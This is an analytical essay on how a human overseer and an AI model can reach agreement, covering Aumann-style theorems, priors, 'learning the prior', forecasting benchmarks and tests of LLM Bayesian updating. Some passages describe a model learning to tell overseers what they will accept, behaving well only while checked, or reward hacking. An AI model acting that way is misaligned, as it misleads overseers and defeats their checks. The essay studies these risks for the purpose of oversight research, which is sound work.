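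The parties in the reporting example satisfy this property. Both can predict that the report will move them apart, but neither can predict whether the probability it assigns to success will rise or fall. The overseer expects to end at 10% or 90% with equal probability, for an average of 50%.

Dorst argues that real people violate the property, using the example of Nathan, who is about to form his first political opinions. Nathan gives a 50% probability to the claim that abortion is wrong and 50% to the claim that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between the two, so he also gives a 50% probability to the claims being either both true or both false. But he knows that most Americans who form opinions come to accept both claims or reject both. If he thinks he has at least a 40% chance of becoming 70% confident that both are true, and the same chance of becoming 70% confident that both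 are false, he should expect his probability that they are either both true or both false to rise to at least 56%.

One could reply that Nathan should already suspect a connection, since a party that is right about one issue may be right about the other. Dorst answers with a more general proof, which assumes that Nathan expects his future opinions on the two issues to go together and does not expect to see the issues themselves as more opposed than he does now. These assumptions are plausible, but they describe an imagined person, so they do not show how often real people violate the property.

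Dorst thinks predictable polarization need not be irrational, because evidence can be ambiguous, meaning that a rational person may be unsure how to respond to it. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make a word, and has a few seconds to check. Finding a word settles the question, but failing to find one is harder to interpret because the person may have missed something obvious.

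In Dorst's example, the person has a 50% chance of finding the word if there is one. A standard Bayesian's confidence that there is a word rises to 100% after finding one and falls to one third otherwise, for an average of 50%. Dorst argues that a person who misses a word may still rationally respond to hints that it is there, and become two thirds confident instead. The average is then 58%, although this response is never less accurate than the standard one. He proves that if a person can expect an update to improve their decisions, the update can violate the martingale property only if the evidence is ambiguous in this sense.

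The result depends on whether people can respond to hints they cannot identify with certainty. If they can, an overseer searching a model's code for bugs could predictably become more suspicious of the model without reasoning badly, because finding a bug is clear evidence, while failing to find one is ambiguous.

### Testing for faulty updating

The martingale property makes it possible to detect some faulty updating without knowing whose prior is right. Consider two overseers who both start at 50% in the reporting example and fall to 10% after a report of success. One thinks the channel is probably dishonest, so would rise to 90% after a report of failure. The other believes bad news and dismisses good news, and would fall to 10% after either report. They respond identically to the actual report, but the second overseer's expected posterior is 10% instead of 50%, which no prior about the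 channel can justify.

Under her assumptions, Alice should expect two studies in favour of deterrence with 30% probability, a mixed pair with 40%, and two against with 30%. Her confidence would move to 96%, 88% and 54% respectively, which average to her original 80% when weighted by probability. She can become more confident after mixed evidence because she would become much less confident after two opposing studies. A supporter who would become more confident in all three cases would be updating incorrectly. To detect this, supporters in the death-penalty experiment would have needed to be asked how each of the three results would change their confidence.

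The test must use the party's own probabilities for the possible results. The overseer in the first section thought a software fix had a 1% chance of working, and each passed test raised that probability. An onlooker who knew that the fix worked could have predicted the rise, but the overseer could not. The overseer gave a pass only a 20.6% probability, and the possible posteriors of 3.9% after a pass and 0.25% after a failure average to 1% when weighted by the probability of each result. A steady drift across many real cases may therefore come from a bad prior rather than faulty updating.

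A party can pass the test and still use evidence badly. A party that ignores all evidence passes because its posterior always equals its prior, and one that applies Bayes' rule to badly mistaken likelihoods also passes. An overseer should therefore also ask for the likelihoods, as the BASIL study did. Failing the test points to faulty updating unless the evidence is ambiguous in Dorst's sense. Such ambiguity is less likely when the evidence is a plain test result than when it is a search through code.

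The test is easier to run on a model than on a person, and researchers have tried versions of it on language models. An overseer can show each possible result to a separate run of the same model, starting from the same prompt, and average over several runs to reduce random variation. A person cannot forget one result before seeing another, so researchers must ask what the person would believe after each result or randomly assign different results to similar people.

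## The case that exchanging opinions can replace a common prior

So far, the overseer and the model have learned from a shared log and ignored each other's opinions, but an opinion can also be evidence. If a careful colleague who has run different tests expects a fix to fail, that is a reason to doubt the fix. A line of theorems that began in economics shows that parties who start with a common prior will come to agree if they keep exchanging opinions. More recent work applies this idea to people and AI systems and tries to remove the need for a common prior.

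### Why parties with a common prior cannot agree to disagree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two parties have a common prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. A fact is common knowledge if both parties know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The parties may have seen quite different evidence and need not reveal it.

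The proof is short. Let C be everything that the parties' common knowledge leaves possible. If the overseer's posterior for event A is common knowledge, then the overseer would hold the same posterior after any evidence compatible with C. Averaging over all that evidence gives the same number again, and this average is the overseer's prior probability for A given C. The same reasoning applies to the model:

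P_overseer(A given C) = overseer's posterior

P_model(A given C) = model's posterior

With a common prior, the two left sides are equal, so the posteriors are equal too. If the priors differ, the posteriors may also differ.

Conversation can produce the common knowledge that the theorem requires. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) describes a procedure that the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied in 1982. The parties take turns announcing their current probabilities, and each updates on the other's latest announcement. If there are finitely many possible states of the world, they agree after finitely many announcements.

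One of Aumann's examples, recast as a search for a bug, shows how this works. The bug is equally likely to be in any of four files, and the question is whether it is in file 1 or 4 rather than file 2 or 3. It is in file 1. The overseer's evidence shows whether the bug is in the first two files or the last two, while the model's evidence shows only whether it is in file 4. Each knows what kind of evidence the other has.

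The overseer, who has narrowed the search to files 1 and 2, announces 1/2. The model learns nothing from this, because an overseer who had narrowed it to files 3 and 4 would also have announced 1/2. The model has ruled out only file 4, so it announces 1/3. The overseer's estimate does not change, so the overseer announces 1/2 again. The second announcement is informative, because an overseer who had narrowed it to files 3 and 4 would have dropped to 0 on learning that file 4 was ruled out. The model concludes that the bug is in file 1 or file 2 and raises its estimate to 1/2.

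Parties can also agree without pooling what they know. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, each party sees a different toss, and both must estimate the probability that the tosses match. Both announce 1/2 and agree at once, although together they could have answered with certainty.

### How long the conversation takes

Aaronson, a computer scientist, found that two parties with a common prior will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after exchanging at most 1/(δε²) messages. For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 1,000 messages, however much each party knows. He had suspected that such conversations might take absurdly long, which would have explained why honest people still disagree.

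The proof tracks the average square of a party's estimate, taken over all possible states of the world. Learning can only raise this average. As long as the probability that the parties differ by more than ε is at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². Since estimates lie between 0 and 1, the average square cannot exceed 1, so that probability must fall below δ within 1/(δε²) messages. Aaronson shows that two-bit messages meaning "high", "medium" or "low" also suffice, although the limit is then a larger multiple of 1/(δε²).

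The probability 1 − δ is calculated from the parties' shared prior, so they expect to agree, but may not if that prior is badly wrong about the world. They must also report their opinions honestly. Even then, they behave unlike people in most arguments. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. After telling Bob her estimate, Alice should expect his new estimate to average 90%.

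### When neither party has anything to tell the other

Aumann, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, and Aaronson all assume a common prior, and the original software fix shows why they need it. After reading the same log of five passed tests, the overseer gives the fix a 91.2% chance of working and the model gives it 99.999%. If each also knows the other's prior, each can calculate the other's posterior before hearing it. They therefore learn nothing new by announcing their posteriors, and the gap of 8.8 percentage points remains however often they do so.

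Aumann recognised this limit. He thought that reconciling probabilities makes sense when people are implicitly exchanging information, "but not if we are talking about 'innate' differences in priors".

If the overseer did not know the model's prior, the announcement would reveal it. Learning this fact about the model would give the overseer evidence about the fix only if the overseer thought the prior reflected something relevant about fixes.

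### Nayebi's framework

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) tries to prove that agreement is possible without a common prior. He says that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a model infers what a person wants while working with them, assumes a common prior. Debate does not, by his account, but it needs a correct and unbiased judge.

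In Nayebi's framework, N parties, some human and some AI, discuss M tasks. Each task has D possible states and a function f that gives every state a score between 0 and 1, such as how harmless an answer is. The parties start with their own priors and announce their expected scores. They have reached agreement when, for every task and every pair of parties i and k,

Pr( |E_i[f] − E_k[f]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

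where E_i[f] is the score that party i expects given everything it has learned.

To measure how far apart two parties start, Nayebi uses a prior distance that Ziv Hellman introduced in 2013:

ν = the smallest value of ‖P_i − p‖ + ‖P_k − p‖ over all distributions p

The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences across all states. The distance is zero only if the parties have a common prior. When each party has a single prior, the distance equals ‖P_i − P_k‖, which is twice the total variation distance. For the priors of 1% and 99% on the fix, the distance is 0.98 + 0.98 = 1.96, close to the maximum of 2.

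Nayebi's 2025 preprint, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, gives an upper limit for two parties and one task of

O( D + 1/(ε²δ²) ) messages

where O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. The first term covers the search for a common prior, and the second covers reaching agreement once the parties have one. The general limit in the 2026 paper is O( MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) ).

For two parties, one task and ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is 10,000. Aaronson's limit of 1,000 is tighter, but the difference hardly matters when D is large. If a state is a record of n pass-or-fail results, D is 2ⁿ:

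| Results in the record | Possible states, D | Order of the limit, in messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 million |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 10^30 |

At a billion messages per second, 10^30 messages would take about 32 trillion years. More parties and tasks also raise the limit quickly. With five parties and ten tasks, the second term alone is about 800 billion.

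### How much communication is unavoidable

Nayebi also proves a lower limit on communication. In the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits for N parties and M tasks. For two parties, one task and ε = 0.1, this is about 13 bits before constant factors, whatever the value of D.

A lower bound that grows with D applies to a narrower class of methods. In these methods, the parties first build a common prior using a set of equations from Hellman and the economist Dov Samet, and each bit they send can change the relative likelihood of any two states by only a limited factor. In the worst case, they need at least on the order of MN² × [Dν + log(1/ε)] bits. With 10^30 states and widely separated priors, no conversation that uses these methods could finish, though one that uses other methods might.

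Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should choose a small set of objectives. The general lower bound supports this only if the number of objectives is enormous, for instance if every state has its own. For two parties and 1,000 objectives, the bound is about 13,000 bits, or less than two kilobytes.

### Limited computation and noisy messages

Real parties cannot calculate exact posteriors over 10^30 states. Nayebi therefore also considers parties that can only work out the score of a given state and draw random samples from any party's prior. They estimate one another's expectations from these samples and add a little random noise to their messages. Aaronson introduced the noise because a small sampling error could otherwise change which message a party sends.

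These parties still reach agreement, but the upper limit on the time they need grows exponentially with D. Even with a common prior, the limit can be enormous. For two parties with ε = δ = 1/2 who must also be hard to distinguish from perfect Bayesians, Nayebi calculates a number of evaluations and samples that has about 19 trillion digits. This is also an upper limit, so a better method might need far fewer.

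Nayebi's lower bound for sampling is easier to interpret. If two priors differ only about a very rare event, the parties need on the order of 1/ν samples to encounter it, where ν is the size of the difference. A difference of one in a million takes about a million samples, and a difference that shrinks exponentially with D takes exponentially many.

Nayebi infers from this that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people score it, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, and that oversight should concentrate on the most dangerous states. The result supports the advice about oversight better than the claim of inevitability, because it applies to parties that wait for rare cases to turn up in random samples, while an overseer can search for them.

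### Where the common prior comes from

In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi summarised the algorithm behind the upper limit. For each task, the parties exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior, then condition on that prior until they agree. Beliefs are compatible if a single distribution yields each party's current posterior when conditioned on what that party knows.

Parties with very different priors can sometimes pass this test. Suppose a fix may be sound, may only hide the crash, or may have no effect:

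| | Sound | Hides the crash | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's prior | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Model's prior | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Common prior that fits both | 21% | 63% | 16% |

The fix actually hides the crash. The overseer's evidence has ruled out "no effect", and the model's has ruled out "sound". The overseer considers "hides the crash" three times as probable as "sound", and the model considers "hides the crash" four times as probable as "no effect". The distribution in the last row preserves both ratios, so adopting it changes neither party's current beliefs, only the weight each had given to a possibility it has since ruled out. A rational party can accept this without special justification.

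Now suppose that both parties have seen the same evidence, which rules out only "no effect". The overseer gives "sound" a probability of 25% and the model gives it 92%. No single prior can yield both numbers from the same evidence. If the parties know each other's priors, further messages will not help, because each can predict what the other will announce. The algorithm repeats its first step until it finds a common prior, so here it would run forever.

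Nayebi's proof relies on a lemma that, as long as the parties disagree, someone will soon receive a surprising message and rule out some states. This follows from Aumann's theorem if the parties have a common prior, but it can fail if they don't, as the example shows. The upper limit therefore does not cover an overseer and a model that still disagree after reading the same log and learning each other's priors, and exchanging opinions cannot replace a common prior for them.

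They could still agree to compromise, but Hellman's distance does not determine which prior they should choose, because every mixture of their two priors gives the same minimum. In the original example, this includes the overseer's 1%, the model's 99% and the midpoint of 50%. After five passed tests, those priors lead to 91.2%, 99.999% and 99.9%. To settle on one prior, at least one party would have to change its mind without new evidence about the fix, which Bayes' rule does not require.

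### Whether a party should keep its own prior

*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes a debate among philosophers about whether disagreement is itself a reason to change one's confidence. Conciliationists hold that a person should revise their confidence substantially when an equally capable colleague disagrees. One of them, Elga, would give both opinions equal weight, which would put the overseer and the model at 95.6% on a simple average. Kelly objects that someone who already has the evidence behind a colleague's opinion may count it twice by treating the opinion as further evidence. His objection applies well to the shared log, unless the overseer suspects that either they or the model misread it.

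Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, instead considers what a party believes about how it came to have its prior. He calls these beliefs a pre-prior. For the prior and pre-prior to be consistent, a party that starts from its pre-prior and learns which priors everyone received should arrive at its own prior.

Suppose the toss of a coin decided whether the model would start at 99% or 1%. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* has a similar example, in which a drunk programmer sets how optimistic an AI will be. Consistency would require

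P_pre(fix works given heads) = 99%

P_pre(fix works given tails) = 1%

But the toss has nothing to do with whether the fix works, so both probabilities should equal the model's pre-prior probability that it works, which is impossible because the two differ. If the model believes this account of its origin, it cannot consistently keep its prior of 99%.

Hanson argues that a consistent party must believe that its own prior would have been different only if the chances of the relevant events had also been different. It must also believe that variations in the other party's prior have no further connection to those chances. If both parties hold these beliefs and agree enough about where their priors came from, their priors must be the same.

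This gives the overseer and the model something to investigate. If the model's 99% comes from training on published fixes, and developers seldom publish fixes that failed, the model has a reason to lower that number. Likewise, the overseer has a reason to raise the 1% if it comes from one unusually bad project.

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* takes the argument seriously but calls it "not clearly right". One difficulty is that a pre-prior is a set of probabilities, so two parties can start with different pre-priors. They may then read the same training record and still disagree about how much to trust the model's prior.

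Aaronson rejects the common prior even as an idealisation for explaining disagreement. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Cowen and Hanson ask where different priors could have come from. As Aaronson recounts the argument, two people presumably shared a prior before whatever influence made them differ. He replies that some influences set a person's prior, as when five-year-olds go to Sunday school. He also thinks that calculating what one would believe with someone else's prior is very different from adopting that prior. His point about how priors are set applies even better to a language model than to a person, since there was no time before its training when the model shared its overseer's beliefs.

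### Agreement through a track record

The parties may not need to settle whose prior is right if they can check many forecasts against outcomes. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces the common prior with a requirement that each party's forecasts be calibrated. For example, about 70% of the fixes that a party gives a 70% chance of working must work. The forecasts must also be calibrated within each group of cases in which the other party has just made the same announcement.

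Suppose that, for each fix in a large group, the overseer's final forecast is a 30% chance of success and the model's is 70%. The share of fixes that work cannot match both forecasts, so at least one party is miscalibrated and has a reason to change that does not depend on the other's prior. Checking calibration this way requires many similar cases with known outcomes, which the parties would have for routine fixes but not for a single decision about an unfamiliar system.

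## The case for having the model reason from the human's prior

If an overseer and a model cannot reach a common prior through discussion, developers could try to make the model reason from the overseer's prior. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to do this in 2020. He argued that a neural network's own prior, its tendency to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well, is the wrong one and that this is a safety problem.

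### Why the network's prior might be unsafe

The network's prior depends on technical details of training, not on anyone's judgment of what is reasonable. Christiano thought it was far from what an ideal person would believe after studying the same data. A network therefore needs more data than it should, and it may generalize to new cases in ways that people would reject.

More data would eventually correct much of this. Theorists call a prior P universal if, for every computable prior Q, there is some constant c above zero such that

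P(record) > c × Q(record) for every possible record of data.

A universal prior P gives some probability to everything that Q does, so in the long run it predicts about as well as Q. But c, the weight P initially gives Q's view of the world, can be tiny. If c is 1 in 2^100, it takes about a hundred observations that each favour Q's view by 2 to 1 to bring it level with the alternatives.

Data does not help with questions whose answers nobody can check. A model trained on questions that people can check could learn to answer accurately, or it could learn to give whatever answer looks best to the people checking. Both policies fit the training data, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the prior determines which one the model learns. *Notes on learning the prior*, a critical overview of the proposal, explains that Christiano thought the second policy might be much simpler, because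 it deals only with what people can verify. A network that favours simple rules might therefore learn the second policy.

Christiano also worried that a network with a poor prior might predict best by containing a program that reasons from a better prior. That program might predict well only as a means to some other goal, and might stop predicting well once nobody could check its predictions.

He considered the objection that safe and unsafe systems would both use neural networks and so have the same handicap. He answered that a system that serves people's real interests needs answers to questions nobody can check, while a system with a simple goal may never need them. He thought it was unclear how serious these problems would be in practice.

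### Huskies on snow

Christiano called his proposal "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him, later explained a simplified version under the name "imitative generalization", with photographs of dogs as her example.

Suppose every husky in a large set of labelled photographs is standing on snow, while some huskies in a second, unlabelled set are on grass. Two rules fit the labelled set equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the other is that a photograph shows a husky if its bottom half is mostly white. A network may well learn the second rule and misclassify the huskies on grass. People find the first rule far more plausible, even if they have never heard of huskies.

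Developers could ask people to label the second set, but Barnes supposes that the labellers do not know the breeds and cannot study the whole labelled set. The proposal is to search for a written explanation, Z, that would let them do the job. The search looks for the Z with the highest value of

log P(Z) + the sum over all labelled photographs of log P(label given photograph and Z)

where both probabilities are human judgments. The first is how plausible a person finds the explanation before seeing the data. The second is how probable the person would consider one photograph's label if the explanation were true. By Bayes' rule, the total is the logarithm of the explanation's posterior probability, apart from a constant, provided that the labels are independent once Z is known. It therefore approximates what the person would believe after studying every photograph, although nobody has to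 look at more than one at a time. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, so the search does not need a person at every step.

Once the search has found the best explanation, people use it to label a random sample of the new photographs. Developers then train a network to imitate those labels and let it label the rest. This network still has its own prior, but it only has to extend the labels to photographs like those in the sample. People who have read that a husky looks like a wolf make the generalization from snow to grass.

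Evidence can still outweigh the human prior. Suppose people consider the wolf-like description 10,000 times as plausible as the snow rule, and the two explain 1,000 labels equally well. The odds stay at 10,000 to 1. But if the snow rule led people to give each correct label a probability of 99%, and the description only 98%, the data would favour the snow rule by about 26,000 to 1. That exceeds the prior odds against it, so people would have to take the snow rule seriously.

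### What its supporters see in it

Supporters favour this approach mainly because the model's behaviour in new situations would rest on judgments that people endorse. The overseer and the model would have a common prior by design, in the sense used in the earlier theorems. If they still disagreed, the overseer could search the explanation for the claim that caused the dispute.

An ordinary explanation from a model is less useful, because nothing guarantees that it matches the reasoning behind the model's predictions. In this approach, people use the explanation to make the predictions, so an explanation that left out something important would predict badly and the search would reject it.

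The approach could also give an overseer access to a model's knowledge. A model trained on a billion examples may contain knowledge that no person could extract from them. If the model had to explain that knowledge, people could apply it to questions that they could not have directly trained the model to answer.

### Explanations too large to read

A person could easily judge a few pages about dog breeds, but an explanation of everything a large network knows might be far longer than anyone could read. Christiano suggested that models could help people use such an explanation, for instance by debating, with each side citing the relevant passages.

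*Notes on learning the prior* argues that this helps with only half of the problem. A person may need only the passages about similar dogs to label one photograph, but has to consider the whole explanation to judge how plausible it is, because claims that are plausible separately can conflict. If an explanation makes 1,000 independent claims, each with a 99.9% probability of being true, the chance that all are true is about 37%. If two claims contradict each other, that chance is zero, and a reader who sees a few pages at a time may never notice the contradiction.

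Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. People recognise dogs largely by unconscious pattern recognition, and a written substitute would have to describe how to find edges and shapes from individual pixels. Barnes therefore considered using a network as the explanation, with written notes on what its parts detect. This brings back the original problem in another form, because the note "husky detector" on a part that detects snow fits the labelled photographs perfectly. Someone would have to notice that the part responds to white ground, not to ears and tails.

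The explanation may turn out to be a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Notes on learning the prior* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who took up the proposal in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), expected this. The overview raises the question of whether the proposal then becomes a version of "microscope AI", in which people study a trained network to learn what it knows and never use its predictions directly.

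### Costs, motives and missing tests

Searching for an explanation that people can use is probably harder than training a network on the labels, and the explanation may predict less accurately. Christiano acknowledged that forecasts made with a short explanation would be less accurate than even those of a person who had spent years practising on the data. A developer who gives up a lot of accuracy for a better prior risks losing to a competitor who does not.

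The final network may also imitate people for reasons its developers did not intend. Suppose it gives a harmful answer at random once in 100,000 times. If its developers check 10,000 answers, they have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance of at least one harmful answer in the next 100,000 is 63%. Training on a random sample of the new cases makes the answers good on average but does not rule out rare failures, which developers would need other methods to find.

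There appears to be little evidence on whether any of this works. Irving's successor and the overview are mainly theoretical, and Barnes described the approach as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. The husky example shows what the method is meant to do but is not an experiment.

### When the model's prior is better

People can be bad at judging how plausible a claim is before they see evidence. Supporters of the proposal reply that people can always adopt a network's prior if they come to think it is better. But people need some way to find out whether it is better.

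In the original software example, the overseer gave a fix a 1% chance of working before any test, and the model gave it 99%. If most such fixes work, a model that reasoned from the overseer's prior would be worse at its job, and the overseer ought to move toward the model's prior instead. They can find out whose prior is more accurate by recording both forecasts for many fixes and scoring them against which fixes worked.

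The scoring rule should be proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the fix works and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A party that believes the probability is q and reports p expects a score of

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

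The last term does not depend on the report, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. Scoring by the plain difference instead of its square would reward exaggeration, because a party that believed the probability was 70% would do best by reporting 100%.

Suppose the overseer and the model keep their forecasts for ten fixes, and seven of the fixes work:

| Forecast for every fix | Score if it works | Score if it fails | Average over the ten |
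|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer, 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.686 |
| Model, 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.294 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The model's prior did much better than the overseer's, but always saying 50% would have beaten both. For the next fix of this kind, the overseer has good reason to raise the 1% and the model to lower the 99%.

Ten fixes is a small sample. If only 40% of fixes worked in the long run, the overseer's prior would be closer to the truth, but the model would still score better in about 17% of ten-fix trials. With 100 fixes per trial, that falls to about 2%.

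Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, connects this test to Bayes' rule. Each party's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what happened. The difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the parties' priors, a ratio also used in the proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Here that ratio is 99⁴, or about 96 million to 1 in the model's favour. An onlooker who considered only these two priors would become almost certain of the model's prior, even though 99% is clearly too high.

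### Models against expert forecasters

ForecastBench applies this kind of scoring to real events. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the benchmark's questions are about events whose outcomes are still unknown, so models cannot have learned the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others from databases of figures such as share prices. The benchmark compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

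The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier comparison, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected that models would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before the projected date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

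The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute planned a new round for autumn 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a separate contest with newer human forecasts. Ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

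An overseer can therefore no longer assume that a person's forecast is better. But these results do not show whose prior is better. On ForecastBench, the people and the recent models answered different questions, and both saw the market price for each market question. Higher scores on the benchmark's index are better, and always answering 50% scores 50. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that simply repeating the market price would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

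Most of the information those baseline models had about market questions therefore came from other people's forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a similar complaint about the parity result, noting that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price.

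To compare both their priors and how well they update, an overseer and a model would need to forecast the same events twice, once before seeing any evidence about them and once after reading the same material. The first scores would measure their priors, and the change in scores would measure how much each gained from the evidence. A model could have a good prior and update badly, or the reverse, and training it to update better would not by itself improve its prior.

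### Questions that never resolve

A good record on some questions may not carry over to others. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested the models of the time on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, they did significantly worse. Experts told Alexander that models were probably still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

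Causal questions are harder to score because only one possible history happens. If a team releases a fix, nobody sees what would have happened if it had waited. The institute is studying such forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Replaying the game gives them an answer to score forecasts against, but only for questions about the game.

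Track records are even less useful for the questions that worried Christiano. A model that answers accurately and one that says whatever its overseer will accept can score the same on every question that someone eventually checks. If they do, their records give no reason to trust one more than the other on questions that no one checks.

Questions about what people should want may have no outcome to score. Suppose a model forecasts that delaying a release by a week would spare 450 users a crash. Its record on similar forecasts is a good reason to believe the number, but it does not show whether sparing those users is worth a week's delay. The team could ask the model to forecast what users will say about the delay in a survey, then check the forecast against the responses. But the survey would not show whether the users were right, and neither would a model that could infer their wishes perfectly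 from their choices.

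## Do language models update on evidence as the theorems assume?

A good forecasting record shows that a model's probabilities are accurate, but not that the model updates them correctly on new evidence. The theorems on merging assume that each party's probabilities are coherent (they obey the rules of probability) and that each party updates by Bayes' rule. A party that does both will reach the same probabilities regardless of the order in which it sees exchangeable data (data whose order carries no information), because likelihood ratios multiply to the same product in any order.

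Language models have often failed on all three counts. Recent results suggest that how well they do depends a lot on whether they can work through the calculation before answering.

### Betting against a model's probabilities

If a party's probabilities are incoherent, someone can offer it a set of bets that look fair at those probabilities but lose money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the answers of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. They took questions about future events from ForecastBench and wrote variants of them, which gave 30 test cases, ten for each of three rules. Gemini broke all three rules when it answered related questions in separate conversations:

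| Rule | One answer | Related answer |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China does not: 88% |
| A narrower event is never more probable than a broader one | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | Russia controls at least 75%: 80% |
| Two descriptions of one event get the same probability | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

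At the prices in the first row, Gemini should be willing to pay $35 for a ticket worth $100 if the blockade happens and $88 for a ticket worth $100 if it does not. Together, the two tickets would cost $123 and always pay exactly $100.

When the models answered related questions in separate conversations, their answers broke the rule in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered the questions in one conversation, with their earlier answers in view, Gemini failed in three of the 30 cases and Gemma in one. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting record to apply them to.

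The researchers counted any deviation as a violation, so the failure rates do not show how large the errors were. Answers of 60% and 41% for an event and its opposite would count the same as answers of 35% and 88%. The questions in at least one supposedly equivalent pair also differ in meaning, because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

Coherent answers within one conversation may also offer little reassurance, because a model can produce them by simple subtraction. A model that has put the chance of a blockade at 35% can then give 65% for no blockade. If it had been asked about no blockade first, the same model might have answered 88%, and then 12% for a blockade. Each conversation would be coherent, but the model would have given two different probabilities for the same event. The merging theorems assume that the model has one prior, so an overseer may have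 to record one set of answers and supply it to every later run. Filbry and colleagues also recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs from one conversation to the next.

Coherence is also separate from acting on stated probabilities, which Smolin and Wilder found capable models largely do. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can sincerely hold and act on probabilities that do not fit together. It therefore tests coherence separately by checking whether a model's overall probability equals the weighted average of its probabilities in each possible case.

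### Updating without room to calculate

Some tests read a model's beliefs directly from the probabilities it gives to the next words, without letting it reason first. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) used this method on models from five families. In one case, the two competing hypotheses are that the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen and that it is William Shakespeare, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers."

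For each pair of hypotheses, the researchers took the probability the model assigned to the evidence under one hypothesis and divided it by the probability under the other. The logarithm of this likelihood ratio is the update that Bayes' rule requires. They compared it with the actual change in the model's log odds across 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and conversation. They call the correlation between the two the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, and it would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian. It rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters.

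Even the larger models moved less than half as far as they should have. The best slope was 0.48, which turns a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 into about 1.9 to 1. At that slope, the five passed tests in the software fix example would count as 28 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1, and a party that started at 1% would reach 22% instead of 91%. This fault alone would only delay agreement, since the party would need about twice as much evidence. But about a quarter of the larger models' updates also went in the wrong direction.

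These models had no instruction training, and none was much larger than 15 billion parameters. Imran and colleagues are unsure whether the probability a model assigns to a sentence is a good measure of the belief that guides its actions. They also suspect that the small updates are related to their evidence sentences being improbable text.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) took another approach and asked models for their priors and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses. They multiplied these and compared the result with the posteriors the models gave. The two did not consistently match.

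A much smaller test suggests that a model may hardly use its prior. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a system that searches datasets for results that surprise a language model, which meant measuring the model's beliefs before and after each result. In a note added in February 2026, they report giving GPT-4o, now an old model, the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan". Its prior was 96%, and its posterior was 51% after it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against. Their own method of combining the prior with the evidence gave 74%. They conclude that the model ignored its prior.

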